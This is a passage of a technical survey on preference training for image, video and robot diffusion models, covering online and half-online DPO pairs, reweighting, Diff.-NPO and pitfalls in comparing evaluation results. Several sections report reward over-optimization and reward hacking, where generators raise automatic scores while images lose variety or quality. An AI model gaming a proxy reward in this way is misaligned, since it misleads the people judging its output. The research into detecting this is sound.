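| Compression for faster generation | – | 7.0% |
| Further offline DPO, 200 steps | Pairs aimed at the new distortions | 4.5% |

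The half-online stage was meant to improve how well the videos followed instructions. In a blind comparison on 256 test cases, people preferred the new version 86 times and the old version 22 times, and called the rest ties.

These numbers can't be used to rank the three kinds of pairs, because each stage began where the previous one had ended and had a different purpose. Online DPO went first, when there were the most distortions to remove. A fair comparison would start every method from the same model with the same budget, but that would take a lot of compute, since the full pipeline takes about 64,000 GPU hours.

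Pan and colleagues show that when a language model trains on half-online pairs, with fixed winners and new losers generated by the policy throughout training, DPO essentially reduces to SFT on the winners. The push away from the policy's own samples averages out, as it does at the start of a self-play round. If this holds for video, pairs with good stored videos mostly teach the policy to imitate them, and pairs with bad ones mostly teach it to avoid them. Fully online DPO avoids this problem because a judge decides which samples lose, so the losers are worse than the policy's average output.

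Taking every winner from outside the trained model can also do harm. In a language-model test, Wang and colleagues used Qwen's answers as winners and the trained model's answers as losers. They dropped every pair in which Qwen's answer had the lower reward, but the result was still worse than training only on the model's own answers. They suspect that this rule distorts the preferences because the model's own answer never wins, even for prompts where it is better. Half-online DPO partly avoids this problem by also pairing new samples as winners with bad stored videos as losers.

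Zhu and colleagues also found a mismatch between the noise levels used in training and those used in generation. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO trains on all noise levels, but a video generator uses only a small number of them to turn noise into a finished video. Diffusion-APO trains mostly at or near the levels that the generator uses. In a test with Wan2.1 and 19,000 human-labeled pairs, Diffusion-APO reduced the share of distorted videos from 21% to 8%, while ordinary Diffusion-DPO reduced it to 15% with roughly equal computing power.

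OnlineVPO, an earlier online method for video, trains on newly sampled videos and periodically updates the reference model, according to Zhu and colleagues. The survey by Wu and colleagues lists it as one of only two online methods for diffusion models that use DPO. Most of the others use reinforcement learning.

Among released image models, SD3-Medium and Qwen-Image both used human labels, and Qwen-Image's pairs include the model's own samples.

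### Reweighting old pairs

Instead of generating new images, a developer can give more weight to the old ones that resemble the policy's current output. The standard method, importance weighting, rests on an identity that holds for any quantity $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution that produced the old images. If 80% of the old images are blurry but only 20% of the policy's images are, each blurry image gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and each sharp one a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The weighted dataset then has the same mix of blurry and sharp images as the policy's output. But a fifth of the images have most of the total weight, so 1,000 old images give an average about as precise as 308 new ones would. The loss of precision is worse for preference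 pairs because both images need a weight. And if the policy has a new fault that no old image shows, reweighting cannot supply an example of it.

The formula also needs the probability of each image under the model that made it. For Pick-a-Pic, this would involve several generators at many guidance scales. Even for a single diffusion model, the exact probability is intractable. *SIPO* (2025) therefore computes a ratio for each denoising step. In one version, the ratio is

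$$w_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, x_0)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the step back toward the training image $x_0$, and the numerator is the probability that the policy would take the same step. A low ratio means that the current policy is unlikely to take that step. The other version divides by the reference model's probability instead, which corrects for the source of the images only if the reference model generated them.

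*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines a cruder weighting method for language models, called weighted preference optimization. It multiplies the DPO loss by the policy's probability for the answers, without dividing by their probability under the model that wrote them. This adjustment would be correct only if that model had been equally likely to produce each answer, but it still consistently improved on ordinary DPO in the paper's experiments.

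### Instability over many rounds

In Diffusion-DPO, Fu and colleagues saw the policy widen the gap in denoising error between the two images by getting worse at denoising the loser. New pairs don't prevent this failure, and repeated rounds can make it worse, because each round starts from a model that the last one may have damaged.

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, ran into this with robots. They trained diffusion models that control a robot arm, collecting new movements from the current policy before every round. Diffusion-DPO was unstable because the error on the losers kept growing. They made several changes:

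- They capped the credit the policy could earn by raising the loser's error. Once that error was 0.02 above the reference's, any further rise added a penalty.
- The previous round's policy became the new reference.
- Winners and losers came from stores of recent samples, not just from the latest round.
- They limited the size of each update and used a running average of the policy's weights.

Together, these changes made training much more stable, but the researchers don't report what each one contributed. The cap addresses the cause most directly. It resembles both Fu and colleagues' remedy and the target for the gap in the anatomy experiments. The stored samples make the pairs more varied but the data slightly less on-policy.

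### Loss of variety

Updating the reference has a cost of its own. The ideal solution of the DPO objective multiplies the reference's probability for an image by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the image's reward. If the policy becomes the reference after every round, the factors accumulate, and after $n$ full rounds the policy is

$$p_n(x \mid c) \propto p_0(x \mid c)\,\exp\big(n\,r(c, x)/\beta\big)$$

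Suppose a model draws two styles equally often, and one full round of training raises the share of the higher-scoring style to 73%. With a fixed reference, the share stays at 73% in later rounds. If the reference is replaced after each round, the share reaches 88% after two rounds, 95% after three and 99% after five. The other style nearly disappears, even if its scores are only slightly lower.

Losing variety also makes later training less effective. If all eight candidates for a prompt look alike, the best and worst barely differ, and the scorers may rank them by chance. Near-identical pairs are also the most likely to raise the winner's error.

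The robot experiments suggest that variety in the initial policy matters. Rho and colleagues trained two versions of a robot policy to lift a bowl about 15 cm, one on lifts of 12.5 to 17.5 cm and the other on lifts of 14 to 16 cm. They then trained both on preferences for higher lifts. The more varied version reached about 24 cm and still completed its task more than 85% of the time. The other reached about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly 50%. This test used PrefPI's own method instead of DPO, but any method that learns from the policy's samples depends on some of them being better than others.

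### Playing against the previous policy

Hu and colleagues' method, Diff.-NPO, keeps both references. They present it as a game in which two policies compete to make the images a judge prefers. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing alone. The judge only has to compare images, so the theory doesn't require every image to have a fixed score.

This matters when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer watercolor to photographs, photographs to cartoons, and cartoons to watercolor, each time with a probability of 70%. Each style still has a win rate against whatever the policy currently draws. If 60% of its images are watercolors, 30% are photographs and 10% are cartoons, a watercolor beats a random image from the policy with a probability of

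$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

The figure is 0.40 for a photograph and 0.56 for a cartoon. The game therefore favors cartoons, the rarest style, even though most people prefer photographs to cartoons. As cartoons become more common, photographs gain. Without a pull toward a reference, the equilibrium is an equal mix of the three styles.

In theory, each update changes the policy $p_k$ to

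$$p_{k+1}(x \mid c) \propto \exp\left(\frac{P(x \succ p_k \mid c)}{\eta}\right)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)^{\gamma}\;p_k(x \mid c)^{1-\gamma}$$

where $P(x \succ p_k \mid c)$ is the image's win rate against the current policy and $\eta$ limits the size of the change. The constant $\gamma$ divides the pull between the original model and the latest policy. With $\gamma = 1$, only the original counts, as in ordinary online DPO. With $\gamma = 0$, only the latest policy counts, and nothing holds the model near its starting point.

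An intermediate value of $\gamma$ also limits the loss of variety. In the two-style example, if the scorer's preference stays the same in every round, the preferred style's share levels off at 88% with $\gamma = 1/2$, instead of stopping at 73% or climbing toward 100%.

The training loss is simpler than the theory. Write $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the policy's denoising error minus the original model's, and $s_{\text{prev}}$ for its error minus the previous policy's. The loss is then the DPO loss with the argument

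$$-\beta\Big(\gamma\,\big[s_{\text{ref}}(x^w) - s_{\text{ref}}(x^l)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\big[s_{\text{prev}}(x^w) - s_{\text{prev}}(x^l)\big]\Big)$$

Hu and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$ on SD1.5. The scores are averages on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts.

| $\gamma$ | PickScore | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online DPO) | 21.26 | 34.62 | 0.69 | 5.75 |
| 8/9 | 21.40 | 34.59 | 0.80 | 5.79 |
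| 1/2 | 21.48 | 34.61 | 0.89 | 5.88 |
| 1/3 | 21.34 | 33.97 | 0.78 | 5.79 |
| 1/9 | 21.29 | 34.12 | 0.81 | 5.90 |

Giving the two references equal weight worked best overall. When the original model had less weight, the images matched their prompts less well, as measured by CLIP.

The improvement over online DPO probably has little to do with cycles, because the labels come from an average ranking of eight images, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle. The gradient weight is a likelier cause. If the policy has moved far enough from the original model to give a pair an argument of 3, ordinary DPO gives that pair a weight of only 0.047. If the previous policy is still almost identical to the current one, its half of the argument is near zero, so the total is 1.5 and the weight is 0.18. The policy therefore keeps learning from pairs that would contribute little to the gradient in ordinary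 DPO. Li and colleagues' slowly moving reference has a similar effect.

Diff.-NPO beat the original SD1.5 on CLIP for 60.3% of prompts with the DPO-style loss, but for only 54.8% with the squared error used in an earlier Nash method for language models. The squared error assumes that the better answer sometimes loses, as it would with a human judge. A program that always pairs the best-ranked image with the worst breaks this assumption.

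### Over-optimizing the labeler

Unlike fixed pairs, fresh pairs require the reward model to score the policy's new images at every step, so a bias toward vivid color, for example, can grow with each update.

The results for SDXL on PartiPrompts, a benchmark of varied prompts, contain a possible sign of this. Diff.-NPO beat the original model on 86.7% of prompts according to ImageReward and 85.0% according to the aesthetic score, but on only 45.8% according to CLIP. Online DPO showed a milder version of the same pattern, with 79.9%, 76.7% and 47.3%. CLIP was one of the five labelers, but the other four could outvote it. The average CLIP score hardly changed, so the images matched their prompts about as well as before overall, even though two of the other labelers rated them far higher.

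CLIP's results at least differed from those of the other scorers, but a bias shared by all five would stay hidden. Hu and colleagues expect a broader set of scorers to help.

In Diffusion-APO, people rather than the automated judge rated the videos after each stage, so the drop in distortions from 14.0% to 7.5% during online training can't be only an artifact of the judge's scoring. The offline stage that followed used human-labeled pairs and lowered distortions to 5.0%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to human labelers catching flaws that automated judges often miss. Further training of any kind might also have helped, and a longer online stage would have shown whether more training with the judge would reduce distortions further.

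## Why results from different studies are hard to compare

Most image studies rely mainly on automatic scorers, often the same ones used in building the pairs, whereas Zhu and colleagues had people rate the videos. Studies also differ in how they train their baselines, how many images they generate per prompt and which of those images they score.

### The same scorers build the pairs and judge the result

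Developers have used PickScore, which was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, to filter Pick-a-Pic's pairs, to label new pairs and to evaluate the trained models. Suppose PickScore overrates soft lighting. When it is used to label pairs, the softly lit image is chosen too often, so a model trained on those labels produces softer lighting and gets a higher PickScore. The higher score then looks like evidence that the labels were good.

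A scorer can rank ordinary generators well and still overrate one trained on its labels. Kirstain and colleagues had good evidence for recommending PickScore for evaluation. They ranked 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale by real users' choices and compared this ranking with each scorer's. The correlation was 0.79 for PickScore, 0.67 for the original HPS, 0.49 for ImageReward and 0.31 for CLIP. However, none of those generators had been trained to raise its PickScore, so the correlations don't show how well PickScore ranks generators that have been.

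Using human-labeled pairs reduces the overlap between training and evaluation but doesn't remove it. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) introduces DMPO, a variant of Diffusion-DPO that trains on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic v2. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces APO, which trains on the same data and is unrelated to the video method Diffusion-APO. Both papers use PickScore as a judge, and PickScore was trained on choices made by the same users. If those users preferred Dreamlike's photographic look, training would pass that preference to the model, and PickScore would then give the model's images higher scores for it.

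| Method | Who or what selected or labeled the pairs | Main judges | Scorers in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | Pick-a-Pic users | PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, aesthetic score, ImageReward | None, but PickScore learned from the same users |
| APO | Pick-a-Pic users | PickScore, CLIP, aesthetic score, ImageReward, people | None, but PickScore learned from the same users |
| SPIN-Diffusion | Pick-a-Pic users (winners only) | PickScore, HPS, aesthetic score, ImageReward | None, but PickScore learned from the same users |
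| FiFA | PickScore and a language model selected, users labeled | PickScore, HPSv2, aesthetic score, people | PickScore |
| DeDPO | PickScore selected, users and Qwen labeled | PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward, people | PickScore |
| RealAlign | PickScore | PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3, UnifiedReward, DeQA, aesthetic score, people | PickScore |
| Syn-Pic | HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore, ImageReward | DSG score, Q-Align, people | None of these |
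| Semi-DPO | Users and five scorers, then the model itself | PickScore, CLIP, aesthetic score, ImageReward, MPS | All but MPS |
| BalancedDPO | HPS, CLIP, PickScore, aesthetic score | The same four | All four |
| Diff.-NPO | PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, aesthetic score, ImageReward | The same five | All five |
| Damaged hands and faces | People | Gemini 3 Pro, HPSv3, people | None |

Evaluating a model with a different preference scorer from the one that labeled its training pairs may not remove a bias that both scorers share. PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 all favor attractive faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* also found this bias when it tested scorers on 16,000 portraits edited one attribute at a time, but did not find it in two controls, CLIP and the aesthetic score. If PickScore labels the pairs and HPSv3 judges the model, the bias can affect both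 the labels and the evaluation.

### What a gain in score can mean

Yuan and colleagues checked how often four scorers agreed with users' choices on a sample of 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic's training set.

| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 74.07% |
| ImageReward | 62.00% |
| HPS | 61.54% |
| Aesthetic score | 51.89% |

PickScore had probably trained on many of these choices, which would make its figure too high. If the sample amounts to 500 independent pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. In that case, ImageReward and HPS are indistinguishable, and the aesthetic score may be no better than chance.

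These rates limit what a win rate can tell us. Suppose people prefer the new model's image on a share $h$ of prompts, and a scorer agrees with people on a share $a$ of pairs. If its mistakes have nothing to do with which model made the image, the new model's win rate on that scorer is

$$w = a\,h + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If a score picks the image people prefer with probability $a = 0.62$, a real preference of 60% shows up as a win rate of only 52.4%. Even if people preferred the new model every time, the win rate would be 62%. Yet SPIN-Diffusion beat Diffusion-DPO on 86.8% of prompts by aesthetic score, for which $a$ is about 0.52. The aesthetic score must therefore be responding to some consistent difference between the two models. That difference could be an improvement that few Pick-a-Pic pairs contain, or a look that raises the score but that people don't care about, and the win rate would be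 the same either way.

Average scores pose a different problem because their units mean little to most readers. PickScore is easier to interpret because Kirstain and colleagues trained it so that the sigmoid of the difference between two images' scores estimates the chance that a user prefers the higher-scoring one. On the scale where SD1.5 scores about 21, a lead of 0.03 corresponds to a 50.7% chance, a lead of 0.3 to 57% and a lead of 0.8 to 69%. Many differences between published methods are below 0.3.

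A win rate can make a small lead in PickScore look much larger. If one model's PickScore is 0.1 higher on every prompt, its win rate is 100%, although PickScore's preference formula predicts that users would choose its images only 52.5% of the time.

### How the setup moves the numbers

Several studies report scores for SD1.5 before and after Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, so one might expect them to agree.

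| Study | PickScore before | PickScore after | Gain | ImageReward before | ImageReward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion-NPO* | 20.75 | 20.98 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| *When Preference Labels Fall Short* | 20.65 | 21.03 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, released checkpoint | 21.20 | 21.59 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| APO | 21.01 | 21.58 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, the researchers' own run | 21.20 | 21.89 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.05 |

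The largest gain in PickScore is three times the smallest. The two SPIN-Diffusion rows share the same prompts, scorers and way of choosing images, so they show how much the training run alone can matter. The released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint scored 21.59, and Yuan and colleagues' own run of the same method scored 21.89. SPIN-Diffusion's final score was 22.00, so its lead is 0.41 over the released checkpoint but only 0.12 over the new run. The paper's text also gives Diffusion-DPO a score of 21.45, which is the SFT score and looks like a misprint.

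SPIN-Diffusion reports much higher ImageReward scores than the other studies because it generated five images per prompt and kept the best. It chose the image with the highest average of PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, then reported those same four scores. The average used raw scores, so HPS, which varies only by hundredths, had almost no influence on the choice.

Taking the best of five images also favors models whose scores vary more. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If two models have the same average PickScore but standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the more variable model will lead by about 0.23 on the best of five, even though a typical image from it is no better. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* also generated five images per prompt but averaged all five scores, which avoids this effect.

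Selecting the best of many images can improve results without training the diffusion model further. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt with Dreamlike, varying the noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. People preferred the image PickScore ranked highest to an ordinary sample 71.4% of the time.

Some differences arise when researchers copy baseline scores from older papers. In *Diffusion-NPO*, which is unrelated to Diff.-NPO, Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a second model on reversed preferences and steer generation away from it. They mark two baselines in their SD1.5 table as copied from an older paper and state that the other scores come from tests with official weights. The Diffusion-DPO row is unmarked, but its HPSv2 score of 25.05 is close to those of the copied rows (23.97 and 24.91) and well below the 26.84 for the base SD1.5 model.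 On SDXL, however, the same paper reports that Diffusion-DPO raises HPSv2 from 27.89 to 28.58. Most likely, the Diffusion-DPO row in the SD1.5 table was also copied from the older paper, which would make its small PickScore gain an artifact of mixing two setups.

Results also depend on how carefully each method was tuned. APO has a constant that sets how strongly it penalizes changes in sensitive directions. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 increased SD1.5's PickScore on the HPSv2 prompts from 21.43 to 22.01. That increase of 0.58 is larger than Diffusion-DPO's entire gain over SD1.5 on the same prompts, which was 0.51. A carefully tuned new method can therefore beat an untuned baseline even if its central idea contributes nothing.

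### How reliable the human evaluations are

Human evaluations avoid the overlap between scorers, but they vary greatly in size and detail.

| Comparison | Raters | Prompts or image sets | Order of images | Intervals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA and full-data DPO, SDXL | 3 per prompt | 400 prompts | Random | Not given | 54.8% for FiFA, 37.0% for full data |
| DeDPO and naive mixing | About 20 | About 800 image pairs | Models hidden | 95% | 54.1% for DeDPO (50.4 to 57.7) |
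| RealAlign and Diffusion-DPO, SD3.5 Medium | 18 | 60 prompts | Random | Not given | RealAlign ahead, with 19 of 30 anime and concept-art prompts |
| APO, Diffusion-DPO and original SDXL | 40 | 50 sets per rater | Shuffled | Not given | APO preferred for realism in 78% of comparisons and for aesthetics in 76% |

A study with few prompts can detect only large differences between models. When each prompt gives one majority verdict, a model has to win at least 21 of 30 prompts, or 39 of 60, before a standard test at the 5% level rules out an even split. With 400 prompts, about 55% is enough. More raters make the verdict on each prompt more reliable, but they can't make up for an unrepresentative set of 30 prompts. Several votes on the same image pair aren't independent evidence about new prompts, so a confidence interval should account for the grouping.

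Human raters and automatic scorers often agree on which model is better but not on how much better. Raters saw clear gains from FiFA on SDXL and from Croitoru and colleagues' curriculum, but these gains barely showed in the automatic scores. APO's win rate over Diffusion-DPO on SDXL was between 57% and 65% by PickScore, depending on the prompts. But when raters judged realism, which PickScore wasn't designed to measure, they favored APO in over three quarters of comparisons.

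A clear lead on automatic scorers can also nearly disappear when people judge the images. For example, people preferred Diffusion-DRO to SFT followed by Diffusion-DPO on only 34 of 60 prompts. SPIN-Diffusion's main comparison with Diffusion-DPO uses only automatic scorers, so its large aesthetic lead was not checked against human judgments.

### Smoother, more uniform images

A model's preference scores can rise while its images lose texture or become more alike. The evidence for this differs depending on the source of the training signal.

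Wang and colleagues tracked the effects of training on human-labeled pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. FID, measured against COCO photographs, generally rose as Diffusion-DPO and several of its variants trained SD1.5, with the largest rise for Diffusion-DPO, but fell from about 20 to 16.65 with APO. Images for the same prompt also varied less with Diffusion-DPO than with APO, and the gap widened as training went on.

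One toy model generates points on a circle in a 32-dimensional space. Training it with DPO to prefer the right half of the circle moved its points to the right but also left many of them off the circle. Natural images similarly occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, and the DPO loss has no term that specifically keeps the model's outputs there. APO uses the reference model to estimate which directions lead out of that region and penalizes errors in those directions more heavily.

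FID can rise without people liking the images less. Kirstain and colleagues had people rank nine combinations of model and guidance scale on COCO captions, and FID's ranking had a correlation of −0.90 with theirs. The researchers suspect that people like the vivid images that high guidance produces, while FID gives those images a worse score because they differ from ordinary photographs. The FID results for Diffusion-DPO are good evidence that its images became less like photographs, but only the human ratings show whether people liked them less.

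*When Preference Labels Fall Short* found that training SD1.5 on preference pairs often made images smoother or more consistent in texture, but did not reliably make them more realistic. It measures realism by comparing an image's PickScore when the prompt begins with "Realistic photo" and when it begins with "CG render", so this result also depends on PickScore. Adding a stage of training on RealAlign's photographs gave richer texture in the paper's examples. However, Na and colleagues' first attempt at using photographs as the winning images made the model's images too sharp.

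Reward models can push a generator toward a single style. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts and tones. The table shows FLUX.1-dev before and after training with Flow-GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method. Higher scores are better, except in the row for faces.

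| Measure | Before | Reward from HPSv2.1 | Reward from HPSv2.1 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.744 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Faces (lower means more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.276 |
| Art styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| Layouts | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.506 |
| Tones | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.316 |

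When HPSv2.1 was the only reward, the model lost three quarters of its range of art styles, while its ImageReward score rose slightly. Adding CLIP as a second reward prevented much of this loss. In one example, HPSv2.1 gave a high score to an oily, overworked picture generated from a prompt for a minimalist image. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score for glossy images, and Chen and colleagues used this to correct the reward. After training with the corrected reward, FLUX covered more styles than before.

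Flow-GRPO optimizes the reward much more directly than Diffusion-DPO does with fixed pairs, so these losses show which way HPSv2.1 pushes a model, but not how far a fixed dataset would push it. The risk is greater for fresh pairs than for fixed ones. In another reinforcement learning experiment, *DiT-Reward* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rate images every 60 steps for prompt match, visual quality, realism and detail. The training reward kept rising after these outside ratings peaked. Faces and objects became stiff and turned to face the viewer, and unrequested details appeared.

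The people in the images can also become less varied. When *Bias at the End of the Score* adjusted images of Black people to raise their HPS or ImageReward scores, a classifier labeled more than 80% of the results as White. None of the preference scores in these studies measures variety, because each rates one image at a time.

### A fair test of preference pairs

A fair test would vary the images and the labels separately. For each of 5,000 prompts, one could take one pair of images from each of three sources: Pick-a-Pic's old images, new samples from the model to be trained, and new samples from several other generators. People and a reward model would each label every pair, and a third set of labels would be random, giving nine datasets of equal size.

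If human labels beat the reward model's on all three sets of images, the advantage comes from the labels. If one set of images gives better results with either kind of label, the images matter. Human labels might also help only on the newest images, where a reward model trained on older ones makes more mistakes. Only a study that tests each kind of label on each set of images could detect this. The random labels show how much scores change when the pairs contain no information about preference.

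Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Karthik and colleagues varied labels and image sources in their Syn-Pic ablations but had no human labels on the new images. Li and colleagues matched the prompts, number of pairs and training settings in their anatomy comparison, but their four strategies changed images and labels together. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) compares losses instead, using the same SD3.5 Medium starting checkpoint and the same pairs for all its image runs. It treats gains that appear only in the training reward as a sign of reward hacking. Its human evaluation has only 30 prompts.

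The full test would be affordable. At five cents a comparison, 15,000 human labels would cost $750, or $3,750 with five raters per pair. FiFA took about 18 GPU hours to train SDXL on 5,000 pairs. Training on each of the nine datasets with three random seeds would take 27 runs and, at that rate, about 500 GPU hours, less than a third of the estimate for one run on all of Pick-a-Pic.

Every run should start from the same model and use the same loss and number of updates. Pairs with large differences may need a different loss scale from near-identical ones, so each dataset should be tried with the same small set of scales and learning rates, using separate prompts to choose among them. For methods that keep generating new pairs, a second comparison should give every method the same total compute, including image generation and scoring.

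People should compare the models' images on at least 400 new prompts, with model names hidden and left-right order randomized. Separate questions about prompt match, realism and appeal would show where the models differ, and confidence intervals should be calculated by resampling whole prompts. Automatic evaluation should exclude every scorer used to select or label the training pairs, and preferably any scorer trained on the same data as those scorers. Checks of object counts, text accuracy and malformed bodies are more independent than another general preference score. Each model should generate several images per prompt, which can also be used to measure variety, and the reported score should be the average rather than the best.

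Comparisons should include the original model at several guidance scales, because preference training may partly reproduce the effect of higher guidance. If raising the original model's guidance scale gives equally good images, the training has added little.
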